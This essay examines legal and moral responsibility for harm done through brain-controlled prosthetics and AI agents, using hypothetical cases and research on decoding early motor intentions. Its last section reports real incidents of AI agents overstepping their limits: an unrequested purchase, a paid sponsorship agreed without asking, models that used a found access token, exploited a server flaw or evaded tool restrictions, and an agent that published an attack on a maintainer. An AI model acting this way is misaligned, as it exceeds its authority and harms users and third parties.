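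Activity rose sharply hundreds of milliseconds before the reported urge. The researchers traced this rise to changes that began seconds earlier, as soon as the cue appeared.

They then tested whether this activity depended on a choice Smith had already made. Before each of 286 trials, she decided privately whether to take part, without knowing which movement the cue would indicate. She took part in about 65% of them, and on those trials the cue set off planning activity for the movement. When she had decided to sit out, the activity either didn't appear or quickly died down.

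Aflalo and colleagues conclude that the early activity carries out an earlier choice to take part. They compare it to reaching for a cup of coffee, where a person decides to drink but is unaware of the muscle commands that follow. In Caltech's account of the study, Aflalo says the signals "were not making the choice for Nancy" but helped ensure that her choice was carried out.

The evidence for this is good but narrow. Only Smith did the opt-out experiment, and the researchers had to rely on her report of when she chose. They couldn't detect the choice in their recordings before the cue, so either another part of her brain registered it or she chose later than she said.

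Smith also did an experiment without cues, in which she chose freely among three movements. The researchers could predict each movement better than chance from about the time she made the previous one. On the slower trials, this was at least 1.9 seconds before the predicted movement.

This is fairly reassuring about Smith, who had agreed to play a tune or make a movement and left the details to her brain. It is much less reassuring about Tom, who had made no earlier decision to push for his brain activity to carry out. The experiments also didn't involve urges that the participants might have wanted to resist.

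The recordings also suggest why the piano seemed to play itself. A simple decoder stores the average pattern of brain activity for rest and for each movement, then picks the one closest to the current activity. After the cue, the participants' activity moved about halfway to the boundary between rest and movement and stayed there. But on some trials it crossed the boundary, and the decoder signalled a movement before the participant felt any urge.

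Aflalo and colleagues redesigned the decoder to recognise planning as a separate state and to factor in the brain activity just before each moment. The new version did not trigger until about the time of the intended movement. However, they tested it only on recordings, and its predictions relied partly on the experiment's timetable, which would not exist in a quarrel. Still, they showed that a designer can choose how closely a device's timing follows the user's awareness, which could matter a good deal to a developer's liability.

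### What one man felt

Noel's team found a closer match between brain activity and felt intention in the motor cortex, the last stage in the brain before the spinal cord. Their participant also watched a clock, and reported either when he first intended to close his hand or when it closed. On average, his motor cortex neurons began firing more strongly 14 milliseconds after the time he gave for his intention, with an uncertainty of about 120 milliseconds either way.

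A decoder in the motor cortex could still act early. Its score depends on the pattern across all the electrodes, and that score began to show his intention about half a second before he reported feeling it. Moving the electrodes from the parietal to the motor cortex probably makes early action less likely, but a low threshold could make it more likely again.

When the system worked normally, the man felt his intention 71 milliseconds before he felt his hand close. Both times are his own reports, and he judged that his hand closed about half a second before it really did, so the gap doesn't show how long he had to change his mind. When the researchers turned off the muscle stimulation, so that his intention led to no movement, he placed the intention about 200 milliseconds earlier. The moment when a person feels they decided therefore seems to depend partly on what happens next. If Tom testified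 that he felt the urge a fifth of a second before the push, a court would have little reason to trust the figure.

These results come from one man who had used a BCI for more than five years, and whose brain may have adapted to it. Noel and colleagues also point out that they found a correlation and haven't shown that the activity causes the feeling.

### How late a person can stop

Researchers have argued about the timing of decisions since 1983, when Benjamin Libet and his colleagues asked people to move whenever they liked while watching a clock. Electrodes on the scalp recorded a slow build-up of activity, the readiness potential, which began several hundred milliseconds before people reported deciding to move. Libet concluded that the brain starts such movements unconsciously, but that the person can still veto them. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* explains that, on his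 view, someone who feels an urge to hit another person can stop before acting on it.

The neuroscientist Aaron Schurger offers a rival explanation: brain activity fluctuates all the time, and a person who is free to move at any moment tends to do so when the fluctuations cross a threshold. Schurger (2018) models this mathematically in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*. On his account, the brain activity before a movement looks like a plan under way, but the person decides only about 150 milliseconds before moving (*Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement*). If he is right, a device that responds to the early build-up will sometimes act on a fluctuation that would not have led to a movement.

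Aflalo's team accept much of this account, but they saw activity rise consistently on single trials, more than 150 milliseconds before movement. Other experiments suggest that the readiness potential may not appear before more deliberate choices, so a push in a quarrel may not build up in the same way as an idle finger movement.

For Tom, how late a person can stop matters more than when the brain starts preparing. Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested this with a game, described in *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review by members of the same group. Ten people could press a floor button with one foot whenever they liked. They won a point if a light was still green when they pressed and lost a point if it had turned red. A computer monitored their brain activity through scalp electrodes and tried to turn the light red before they pressed.

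People could cancel the movement if the light changed more than about 200 milliseconds before their leg muscles became active, even though the readiness potential had been building for much longer. If it changed later, they couldn't avoid starting to move, though they could sometimes stop before pressing the button.

The 200-millisecond limit varies from one movement to the next, and Matsuhashi and Hallett, whose work is discussed in *Probing for Intentions*, put it at about 130 milliseconds. Both figures include the time it takes to notice a signal and react, so someone who changes his mind without an outside signal might be able to stop a little later. Based on their game, the Berlin group warns designers not to trigger critical actions from early brain signals, because the extra speed takes away people's chance to reconsider.

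### A timeline for Tom's push

Suppose Tom could still move his own arm. Planning activity would rise about 1,000 milliseconds before the arm started to move, as it did in Smith, and he could stop the movement until 200 milliseconds before it started, as in the Berlin game. The other times in this example are invented.

| Milliseconds before his own arm would move | What happens in Tom | Device that fires early | Device that waits |
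|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Planning activity starts to rise sharply | Still | Still |
| 500 | He feels the urge, and the veto window opens | Still | Still |
| 400 | He can still stop himself | Pushes his brother | Still |
| 200 | The veto window closes | Has already pushed | Still |
| 100 | It is too late to stop | Has already pushed | Pushes his brother |
| 0 | His own arm would start to move | Has already pushed | Has already pushed |

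The veto window lasts 300 milliseconds, and the early device takes away the last 200. If Tom changes his mind 300 milliseconds before his own arm would move, the early device has already pushed his brother. The other device hasn't moved yet, and it won't if its decoder detects that the activity has died away. It acts only 300 milliseconds later than the early device, and still 100 milliseconds before his arm would. With a lower threshold, the early device could fire 700 milliseconds before his arm would move, before Tom felt any urge.

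Tom may have lost a longer veto window than the laboratory figures suggest. Aflalo and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people typically reported the urge about 200 milliseconds before moving, which is roughly when players in the Berlin game lost the ability to stop. Together, those figures imply almost no veto window. But people in clock experiments are told to move as soon as they feel the urge, and they have no reason to hold back. An angry man can feel an urge for several seconds and never act on it. The Berlin experiment also timed everything against muscle activity, which a robotic arm doesn't have, so the limit could be different for Tom.

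A device that waits until the window closes can show only that Tom didn't stop himself, not that he decided to push. Whether not stopping himself makes the push his act is a separate question.

Designers could instead require a separate command to start or stop the device. *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech* compares speech BCIs with predictive texting, where the user can reject the software's suggestion before sending it. Continuous speech doesn't allow that step, but a veto command could halt the output partway. A stop command would also work for an arm reaching slowly for a cup, but it would be much less useful for a push, which may be over before the user can give the command.

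### When software guesses the goal

Developers are also using AI to make BCIs faster. In an approach Thinnes-Elker and colleagues described in 2012, the decoder identifies the user's goal and the device works out the movements. The decoder needs less information from the brain signals this way, but the software chooses how to reach the goal, much as Mara's agent did. They also suggested using the goal as a safety check, particularly for robotic arms and wheelchairs, where a misreading is most dangerous. The device could block a movement that doesn't fit the goal.

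Synchron, a company whose BCI lets people select options on a screen by imagining a foot movement, has used AI to find a signal that appears just before a user selects the wrong option. Scientific American reports that the signal comes slightly before the user is aware of the mistake. Synchron had not published the finding by November 2025 and was still deciding how to use it. Synchron could cancel the selection and let the user choose again, or switch to the option the software predicts the user wanted. Switching would be faster, but the software would be guessing the user's intention a second time.

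One volunteer with an implant made by Neuralink, Elon Musk's BCI company, can't speak and has the chatbot Grok suggest and draft replies so that he can keep up with a conversation. Matt Angle, who runs the BCI company Paradromics, describes AI as a "dial" that lets users trade agency for speed. He wonders whether users will feel that the resulting actions aren't theirs, or begin to feel that they had wanted them all along. There is some reason to take this worry seriously, because Noel's participant felt his intention at a different time depending on whether his hand moved.

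### Keeping inner speech private

Speech BCIs can have the same trouble with words that Tom's arm has with movements. Most require users to try to speak, which is tiring for someone with paralysis. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, recorded from the motor cortex of four people who had little or no intelligible speech because of paralysis. When participants only imagined saying a word, they produced a weaker version of the brain activity pattern seen when they tried to say it.

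The researchers decoded imagined sentences in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the decoder got between 14% and 33% of words wrong, depending on the participant. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, tested with two participants, it got between 26% and 54% wrong.

A decoder trained only on attempted speech also picked up some inner speech, so a BCI might say aloud what its user only meant to think. When two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, the decoded numbers went up as they counted, although nobody had told them to count in words. Free thought was much harder to decode. When researchers asked participants to think about a favourite film quote, for example, the output was mostly gibberish.

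Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas*, scanned eight people while they silently repeated syllables, and linked louder inner speech to more activity in the brain areas that control speech. This suggests, though they didn't test it, that a speech implant could be more likely to say aloud an insult someone shouts in their head than a quiet thought.

For people who use a speech implant by attempting to speak, Kunz and colleagues trained a decoder on examples of inner speech labelled as silence. It learned to ignore inner speech and decoded attempted speech about as well as before. Attempting to speak adds a distinct signal, which the researchers call "motor intent", and this helped the decoder tell the two apart. So far they have tested this decoder only on recordings.

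One system for people who prefer to use inner speech stays locked until the user silently says a keyword. In 98.75% of real-time tests with one participant, it correctly identified whether she had said the keyword. That is about one mistake in every 80 tests, which could add up in a device that listens all day.

Tom's developer could borrow the idea of training on silence and train the decoder to treat an urge as rest. Collecting the examples would be awkward, because someone would have to provoke Tom repeatedly. A keyword would have helped him less, because he would probably have unlocked the arm to eat dinner and it would still have been unlocked when the quarrel began.

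## Whether a brain-controlled movement is the user's act

Tom may not have moved a muscle when the arm pushed his brother. Like Holmes's definition of an act, the Model Penal Code's requires a bodily movement, so it would exclude even a deliberate killing by thought if no muscle moved. *Doing Things with Thoughts* (Steinert, Bublitz and colleagues, 2018) reports that German lawyers settled on much the same definition, a bodily movement controlled by the will.

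Sharing an intimate image through a brain implant doesn't fit any of the usual grounds of criminal liability. In *Neurobionic Revenge Porn and the Criminal Law*, McCay (2019) points out that the law punishes bodily acts, omissions and certain kinds of status, such as being found in the United Kingdom, as Larsonneur was.

Judges can't ignore the wording, because courts may punish people only for what the law already forbids. Steinert and colleagues suggest that judges could stretch "bodily movement" to cover devices that stand in for a part of the body, such as a prosthetic arm, but not a drone or a machine across the room. Tom's arm would probably qualify if it is fixed to his shoulder, but this is less clear if it is bolted to the table. It would be odd for a verdict to depend on how the arm is attached. An English judge would have more freedom, because no code there defines an act, although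 Tom's lawyer would quote Lord Denning's phrase "done by the muscles".

Users could also lose out if the law never counts brain-controlled movements as their acts. *Brain–Computer Interfaces, Completely Locked-In State in Neurodegenerative Diseases, and End-of-Life Decisions* considers patients who can control only a BCI, under laws that allow assisted suicide only if the patient takes the drug personally. It argues that if BCI users are held responsible for harming others, they should also be able to take responsibility for what they do to themselves. A rule that nothing done through an implant is an act would shield these patients from prosecution, but it would also treat them as unable to act at all, including to take the drug themselves.

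### Neurons, thoughts or electronics

In *Committing Crimes with BCIs*, Thompson (2021) draws on McCay's work to consider three candidates for the act: the firing of the user's neurons, the user's mental state, and the electronic activity in the device. To choose between them, Thompson adapts two legal tests for causation. The first is whether the result would have happened without the candidate. The second is whether the candidate was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the result.

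The tests usually agree, but they might not if Tom's software had learned that he waves his arm in quarrels and was going to swing it whether or not he sent a signal. His signal would fail the first test because the arm would have hit his brother without it. It could still pass the second if the signal and a working device were enough by themselves.

Thompson concludes that the act is either the neural activity or the device's activity, depending on how well the device is integrated with the user. This could affect whether a user is guilty of an attempt. Tom might decide to push his brother when the device's battery is flat. If the act is the neural activity, he has already done his part and might be guilty, but if it is the device's activity, he hasn't yet done anything.

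Under causal tests like these, too many movements count as acts. Miller, in *Two Problems of Moral Luck for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, describes Paul, who is in a dull faculty meeting with a glass of water in his prosthetic hand. An image of throwing the water at a colleague comes into his mind unbidden, his BCI mistakes it for a command, and the arm throws the water. The throw depended on his neurons, the image and the electronics, so all three pass the first test, yet few people would say that Paul threw the water. For most offences he could point out that he had no guilty mind, but for a strict liability offence, which doesn't require one, he would need to show that he hadn't acted.

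### Stray thoughts and deliberate ones

Steinert and colleagues would widen the legal definition of an act to include "mental acts that produce an effect in the external world". A mental act is something a person does deliberately in their head, such as imagining a hand movement to steer a cursor. Images that pop up on their own don't count, so under this definition Paul hasn't acted.

They also distinguish three kinds of control. Executory control is giving the command that starts a movement, guidance control is being able to steer it once it is under way, and veto control is being able to stop it. They suggest that a movement can be someone's action if the person has executory or guidance control. Veto control alone isn't enough, although failing to use it might be an omission.

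Paul's case gets harder if he pictures the throw on purpose, to amuse himself. He has then performed a mental act with an effect in the world, so the wider definition covers him. Mehta (2025), in *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum*, argues that this problem is built into many BCIs because users control them by imagining movements. A device may therefore carry out a movement that the user was only contemplating. Such a movement is voluntary in one sense but not intentional. If Paul knew that his device could do this, he is rather like a man who mimes throwing a drink while holding a full glass. If he didn't know, his lack of a guilty mind should protect him from most charges.

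The wider definition could also apply to people who have no implant. In an example from Steinert and colleagues, someone has sexual thoughts about another person, who knows about the thoughts and feels very uncomfortable. If the thinker could foresee the discomfort, having the thoughts might count as an act. A legislature could prevent this by limiting the definition to effects produced through a device. Even then, BCI users would lose a freedom that everyone else keeps, because the law would forbid them to think thoughts that make the device hurt someone.

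The proposal works best for devices that act only on a deliberate command. In 2018, Steinert and colleagues expected that unconscious preparation for a movement could not trigger such a device. Nancy Smith's virtual piano shows that some decoders act without waiting for a deliberate command.

### A complicated tool

In *Culpability, control, and brain-computer interfaces*, Rathkopf (2024) argues that, for moral purposes, a BCI is like any other complex tool. He thinks it is confused to say we must find out whether the BCI correctly decoded the user's intentions before we can judge whether the user is culpable.

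Two variations on Tom's case support this view. Suppose the decoder correctly detected the beginnings of a push, but Tom hadn't decided to push. Accurate decoding doesn't make him culpable. Now suppose he did decide to push, but the decoder misread this as a wave and a second fault turned the wave into a push. Few people would excuse him on the grounds that the decoding was wrong.

If Paul's BCI is a tool, we should ask what he knew about it and how carefully he used it. He did nothing wrong if it had never mistaken a daydream for a command before. Some users do think of their devices as tools. One participant in the interview study *What is it like to use a BCI?* says, "I can make a machine do it." But users' sense of control is not reliable evidence that they have it. Steinert and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt considerable control over a virtual hand even though the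 BCI that supposedly moved it did nothing.

The comparison with tools is weaker when the device chooses how to reach a goal. In a hypothetical case from a post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, the owner of a brain-controlled robot sends it out for groceries without enough forethought, and it runs down 40 people at the deli counter. The owner may have been careless, but he didn't hit those people the way a man with a hammer hits someone. Decoding also still matters as evidence. If Tom says he was only reaching for the salt, proof that the decoder misread his attempt to reach would help him most.

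### The lost chance to stop

Weinberger and Greenbaum argue that someone whose device reads early planning signals may be no more responsible than a sleepwalker. Their argument has four steps:

1. Criminal guilt requires conscious control over what one does.
2. The brain starts movements unconsciously, so conscious control depends on being able to cancel them just before they happen.
3. An implant in the posterior parietal cortex picks up the plan before that point, and the device carries it out.
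4. The user has therefore neither decided to move nor had a chance to stop, and may lack the voluntary act, the guilty mind or both.

They accept that many people would find this alarming, because users of such implants would always have a defence.

The first step holds for most serious crimes, as long as it doesn't require awareness of every movement. Steinert and colleagues give the example of a man who drives from Paris to Rome. He changes gear and brakes many times without thinking about it, but it would be strange to deny that he drove there.

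The second step is doubtful. On Schurger's rival account of the readiness potential, the early build-up isn't a decision. The step would also make too many movements count as involuntary. Suppose Tom decides at breakfast to push his brother at dinner, and at dinner the device moves his arm 300 milliseconds before he would have moved it himself. He has lost his last chance to reconsider, but he had all day to change his mind. An able-bodied person also passes a point of no return shortly before moving, and courts don't treat the movement as involuntary for that reason. Losing the veto window should matter only if the person hadn't already decided.

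The third step depends on the decoder as well as the implant's location, as the redesign by Aflalo's team suggests.

One could also reply to the fourth step that the user had already chosen the larger task, as Smith had when she played the piano. If Tom had agreed to wrestle his brother, an early push would have been part of the task he had chosen. But he had switched the arm on to eat dinner, which doesn't involve pushing anyone.

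A prosecutor could say that Tom's larger choice was to use the implant. *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces*, a review of the literature, reports that some ethicists hold users responsible for unintended actions and compare them to dog owners. That might be a good reason to make Tom pay for the broken wrist, but it is a bad reason to call the push his act, because a dog's owner can be liable for a bite that isn't the owner's act.

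The argument therefore succeeds only in fairly narrow cases, where the device acts early on an urge and no earlier choice by the user covers the movement. Even then, a user who is awake must meet the strict English test of a total loss of control. Weinberger and Greenbaum themselves expect that humans will probably always keep some control over their prosthetics. If Tom could have pulled the arm back halfway through the push, a prosecutor would compare him to the diabetic driver who still managed to brake for a queue of traffic.

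### Using an arm that has misfired before

Tom could lack control over the push and still be at fault for using the arm. Weinberger and Greenbaum doubt that the cases on drink and drugs are a good guide here, because a disabled person doesn't choose to use a prosthesis the way other people choose to get drunk.

Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu argue in *When Thinking is Doing* that limited control makes a user less responsible for a particular movement. But people who know that they have only partial control should expect accidents, and in an extreme case using the device might be reckless. They argue that the person's reason for using it also matters a great deal. In their example, Necessary Nina relies on a brain-controlled wheelchair for her everyday life, while Recreational Rick rides one for fun. If each accidentally injures a bystander, Rick's accident seems worse because he had no need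 to take the risk.

Needing to take a risk doesn't always excuse the harm that results. Miller describes Jerry, whose car sometimes veers to the right. Jerry can't afford to repair it, no bus goes to his workplace, and he can't find a job closer to home. One evening the car veers and kills a pedestrian. Miller thinks Jerry plausibly deserves punishment for involuntary manslaughter. That may be harsh, but the pedestrian was in just as much danger as if Jerry had been driving for pleasure.

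Need matters mainly because it affects which precautions we can fairly expect. Decina, who drove despite having epilepsy, could have chosen not to drive. Tom can't feed himself without his arm, so we can't reasonably expect him to give it up after a misfire or two. He could report the misfires to his clinic, ask for a higher threshold and keep the arm out of reach of people he is arguing with. Expecting him to switch it off whenever he feels annoyed would be asking much more, especially since his brother can argue without giving up the use of an arm.

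The comparison with Decina also depends on how much warning Tom had. He could learn very little from a single unexplained twitch. But suppose the arm had twice shoved a carer when he was angry, and he told nobody and then started a quarrel with his brother within its reach. He would have known of a specific danger and ignored an easy precaution. He needs the arm at mealtimes, but that would not explain why he kept it running next to someone he was shouting at. In England, a prosecutor could then argue that he was reckless in the sense the court described in *Bailey*.

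### A plan carried out too soon

Miller's main example concerns blame for a plan. Terry and Barry are each standing on top of a skyscraper with a business rival, Gary, and each forms a plan to push him off in the future if their dealings go badly. Moments later, Terry's conscience makes him drop the plan. Barry would have dropped it too, but his BCI misreads the plan as a command and his prosthetic arms shove Gary to his death. Barry had learned that BCIs can make this error, but he wasn't thinking about it at the time.

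The two men made the same choice, so it seems unfair to blame Barry for a death and Terry only for a wicked plan. Philosophers call this a problem of moral luck, because the amount of blame seems to depend on something neither man controlled.

Miller argues that Barry isn't blameworthy for Gary's death and doesn't deserve punishment for it. Barry could have foreseen the death, but it wasn't reasonable to expect him to, because he would have had to check every passing plan in case his device acted on it. Using a BCI is already tiring. One person in a focus group that Miller cites doubted that they could keep using a BCI spelling device for more than an hour.

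Watching out for violent plans might not have helped Barry, because he can't notice a plan until he has started to form it, and by then the device may have acted. Miller's objection is that Barry would have to watch for more and more kinds of plan. He imagines Carrie, whose BCI submits a fraudulent tax return while she is still planning to send it, and Sherry, whose prosthetic leg presses the accelerator when she only plans to speed after lunch. This objection is not very convincing, because we can expect someone on a rooftop to be careful about murderous plans without also expecting him to monitor his thoughts about tax.

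Tom has a stronger case than Barry because he never formed a plan. If an able-bodied man felt the same urge and let it pass, people might criticise his temper but nothing more. Miller thinks Barry should still feel what the philosopher Bernard Williams called agent-regret, the distinctive regret of a person whose own agency led to harm, even without fault. Tom could feel similar regret about the broken wrist, and tell his brother so, without accepting blame.

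### What a careful user would do

His brother's claim for compensation would depend more on how Tom used the arm than on what Tom felt. In *Applying the Brain-Computer Interface Discourse to Negligence*, Kiel-Chisholm (2024) works through an Australian example in which a driver with brain-controlled prosthetic legs fails to give way and hits another car. The decoder might have missed the signal to brake or mistaken it for a signal to accelerate, or the leg might have moved too slowly.

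Australian courts hold a learner driver to the standard of a reasonably competent one. They could create a separate standard for a reasonable person with a similar BCI, but Kiel-Chisholm is unsure they would, and applies the ordinary standard. Under Queensland's legislation, for example, a court considers how likely and serious the harm was, how burdensome the precautions would have been, and how useful the activity is to society. He thinks the driver could fairly easily have trained with the legs, learned their limits and left extra time to react. The manufacturer might also provide hand controls as an override.

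This is sensible advice for driving, but it doesn't fit Tom's case well. Training could help him give clearer commands, but it wouldn't stop him from getting angry, and he can't move his hands to use hand controls. Kiel-Chisholm also assumes that the device works as its regulator approved it, so his analysis leaves out claims about defective products. Tom's brother would need to identify something that Tom himself could reasonably have done differently.

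### Four versions of Tom's push

No court appears to have ruled on an assault involving a brain-controlled arm, so every result in the table is an argument from older cases. The results assume that the law of England and Wales applies and that Tom had no warning that the arm might misfire.

| What happened | Criminal charge of assault | His brother's claim against Tom |
|---|---|---|
| **Deliberate push:** Tom decides to push, and the arm does it | Probably guilty | Probably succeeds |
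| **Urge with time to stop:** the arm waits, and Tom lets the push happen | Uncertain, but probably guilty if he knew the arm would push unless he stopped it | Probably succeeds if he knew this |
| **Urge with no time to stop:** the arm pushes before he can decide | Probably not guilty | Probably fails |
| **Decoder error:** he reaches for the salt, and the arm pushes | Probably not guilty | Probably fails, though he may have a claim against the developer or clinic |

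If the push was deliberate, Tom's only real defence is that he moved no muscle. That defence would be stronger in a US state that uses the Code's definition of an act, but even there a judge could treat a prosthetic arm as part of Tom's body.

The second version is the hardest. A prosecutor would rely on Denning's rule about impulses. Tom's lawyer would answer, as Steinert and colleagues argue, that being able to stop a movement doesn't make it one's own action. If the court treated Tom's failure to stop the arm as an omission, the prosecutor would also have to show that the law required Tom to stop it. How long he had to stop it matters too. A jury could fairly blame him for letting an urge run for five seconds, but a third of a second is barely long enough to notice the urge.

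Rainey and colleagues give an example close to the third version. During a heated argument, Bob's robotic arm punches a man called Alex, and Bob says he didn't intend it. We would dismiss this excuse from someone who used his own fist, but Bob's may be true. If an English court accepted the same excuse from Tom, it should acquit him outright rather than return the insanity verdict. In *Quick*, the court treated prescribed insulin as an external cause, and a prescribed implant seems no different, even though it is inside Tom's skull. Tom's brother might then get no compensation from him. Weinberger and Greenbaum suggest an insurance fund for people hurt in this way.

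A decoder error should be the easiest case for Tom, but it can be hard to identify. Rainey and colleagues explain that a device that responds to a hazy intention isn't necessarily broken, because the signal may have been close enough to a command. Engineers might therefore disagree about whether Tom's arm moved in error or worked as designed.

Earlier misfires could change the last two results. If Tom knew that the arm had pushed people before, he might be guilty of a reckless assault. If he didn't know but should have, he might have to pay compensation. Morally, he deserves full blame for the deliberate push and some for an urge he chose not to stop. If he had no warning, it is hard to blame him for the other two.

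### What a device log could prove

The American Council on Science and Health's *My Subconscious Made Me Do It* imagines a woman whose brain-controlled wheelchair reverses over her toddler nephew just after she has a malevolent thought about him. The article concludes that nobody could prove whether she intended it. A log of her brain signals and the device's commands might provide some evidence. Weinberger and Greenbaum consider such a reporting function, but expect that nobody will ever add one because it would severely violate users' privacy.

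A log would be most useful for showing what the device did. It could record which movement the decoder detected, how strong the evidence was, where the threshold was set and when the arm moved. If Tom's signals looked like the ones he normally produced when reaching for something, they would strongly support his story about the salt.

It would be much less useful for showing what Tom had decided. Noel's team couldn't settle that kind of question even with full recordings. A court trying to distinguish an urge from a decision would probably learn more from ordinary evidence, such as whether Tom had threatened his brother or tried to pull the arm back.

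Users would lose more privacy if prosecutors also used logs to prove prior fault. Prosecutors would want months of recordings from earlier quarrels, including urges the user never acted on, which people without implants never have to disclose. Courts have begun to deal with brain privacy. *What happens when technology learns to read our minds* (University of Sydney, 2023) discusses a case in Chile's Supreme Court, and in it McCay calls for more attention to how the law should protect the brain's integrity. The recordings may not be the best evidence of prior fault, which depends on what Tom knew. An email to his clinic complaining that the arm had shoved someone would prove what he knew without revealing any brain activity.

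A developer could limit the damage by logging only the commands, scores and thresholds from a few seconds around each sudden movement, and deleting them after a week unless somebody was hurt. Tom could hold the only key, but he might feel he had to unlock the log, because a defendant who pleads automatism has to produce some evidence for it and the log might be all he had.

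## How AI agents complete unfinished instructions

Tom's decoder picks from a limited set of movements. Mara's agent can use any program or account she has connected to it, and it has to work out what she would want from one angry sentence.

### Why instructions are incomplete

Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of someone who tells an assistant to send a document by overnight mail but doesn't name a delivery service. Even if they named one, the instruction wouldn't cover what to do if the office was shut or the price had tripled. For any reasonably complex task, nobody can list every acceptable action or every limit in advance. Computer scientists call this an incomplete objective. Lawyers handle the same problem in human agents through implied authority, which covers what an agent reasonably understands a task to need.

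Some details are missing because the user forgot to mention them, and others because the user never decided on them. A man who forgets to state his budget still has one, and an agent can guess it correctly. Mara had no view about Hartley's files, so her agent could only estimate what she would have said if asked.

An agent can draw on four things to fill a gap:

- **Wording.** "Find me a flight" asks for less than "book me a flight".
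- **Memory of the user.** If Mara had wiped the folders of the last three suppliers she dropped, the agent would have some reason to expect her to do it again.
- **Context.** This includes the files on the server, the web page that is open and the accounts that are logged in.
- **Training.** The model behind the agent first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Its developer then trains it on sample requests paired with good responses, and adjusts it further using scores for its answers, often based on human ratings.

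Riedl and Desai argue that the later stages of training make a model better at inferring what a user left out. That is probably true on average, but the model mostly learns what people usually mean. This works well for overnight mail and less well for Mara, who has an order due in March that other people who fall out with suppliers may not have.

### Three kinds of mistake

An agent can mistake the user's goal. In 2025, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an early agent from OpenAI, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". His column, which the NZ Herald reprinted, explains that he gave it his grocery logins without thinking about the credit cards saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it switched to another site, Instacart, and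 he walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, he got a phone notification about a purchase. The eggs cost $13.19, and the tip and fees brought the total to $31.43, the figure in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*. Fowler had only wanted to find a price. His remark about adding eggs may have made a purchase look like the goal, but he couldn't establish why Operator bought them.

An agent can also have the right goal but choose means the user would reject. Heyneman wanted to speak at Davos, but he didn't want to pay 24,000 francs for it. Yao says that in such cases the user controls the "what" and the agent controls the "how", and thinks the crucial question is whether anyone asked Heyneman about the sponsorship before the agent agreed to it. Nobody did, because he was asleep. The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of the original New York Times story, reports that the agent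 went against his instructions but doesn't quote them. If he told it not to spend money, it broke a rule. If he didn't mention money, it made a bad choice where he had given no instruction, and he bears a little more of the blame for that omission.

Users don't always object when an agent uses methods they didn't request. The programmer Simon Willison asked a Claude model to help find out why a stray scrollbar had appeared in his software. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes coming back from a chore to see it opening browser windows on his computer to inspect the fault. He hadn't told it to use a browser and didn't think it could control one. He watched "in fascination", but another user might have stopped it.

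People also rarely tell an agent when to give up. In October 2026, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, reported several cases in which its models took unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four categories: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, getting around a restriction to reach data, and using link-shortening services to get past the limits of a browsing tool. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts some of them. During a researcher's statistics project, one model found an access token in a state agency's public dashboard and used it to search the agency's database without paying the usual fee. Another model couldn't reach a university's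 online tool it needed for a scientific analysis, so it found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run commands there.

Anthropic calls most of this behavior "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. A human research assistant would usually know that "get me the data" doesn't mean "break into the server if you have to", and few researchers would think to say so.

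Finally, an agent can treat a remark as an instruction. Riedl and Desai cite a hypothetical case in which someone asks how to get out of a boring lecture and the agent phones in a bomb threat. In 2025 they thought training had made agents with harmless goals increasingly unlikely to carry out plans that overtly hurt someone. The break-in to the university server suggests they were too optimistic, at least if breaking into a computer counts as overt harm.

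Mara's agent could have made any of three mistakes. If she wanted to change suppliers and the agent took "gone" to mean erased, it misunderstood her goal. If it understood that she wanted to end the contract but deleted the files in the process, it chose a method she would have rejected. If she was only venting, it treated a remark as an instruction. The loss is $80,000 in each case, but she is least to blame if she was venting and had no reason to think the agent would act on what she said.

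### An agent told not to ask

The coding agent that published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib, had an operator who discouraged questions. Willison (2026) reports in his link blog that the code Shambaugh rejected offered only a minor speed improvement. According to Shambaugh's own account, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the attack was 1,100 words long and appeared eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity.

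The operator later came forward anonymously. In statements that The Shamblog reproduces, the operator says they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me" when the agent reported a comment on its code. A file that set the agent's personality described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down, but also not to be an asshole. The agent could edit this file, and the operator doesn't know when the line about not standing down appeared.

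The operator had given the agent a combative manner, a place to publish and a standing answer to any question it might raise, though none of this amounts to an order to attack anyone.

That assumes the operator's story is true. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. He points out that the research and writing were too fast for a person to have done by hand, and that the agent later published an apology. But nobody can verify who the operator is, and the agent kept running for six days after the attack. These estimates are the judgment of one man, who was also the victim, though he argues against his own preferred explanation quite carefully. If the operator did direct the attack, the agent wasn't filling a gap in its instructions,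 and the case is ordinary harassment with a new tool.

### When asking is worth the trouble

An agent that asked about everything would be useless, so an agent needs a way to choose which questions to ask. A simple formula describes the trade-off. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action, *H* the harm from acting if the user doesn't want it, and *c* the burden of asking, including the interruption and the delay.

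If the agent acts at once, the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*H*. If it asks and the user's answer is reliable, it never takes an unwanted action, so the only cost is *c*. Acting at once is therefore better only when

(1 − *p*)*H* < *c*

Suppose asking costs $2 and the agent is 95% sure.

| Harm if the user doesn't want it | Expected harm of acting at once | Better choice | How sure the agent must be to skip the question |
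|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $1 | Act | More than 90% |
| $200 | $10 | Ask | More than 99% |
| $80,000 | $4,000 | Ask | More than 99.9975% |

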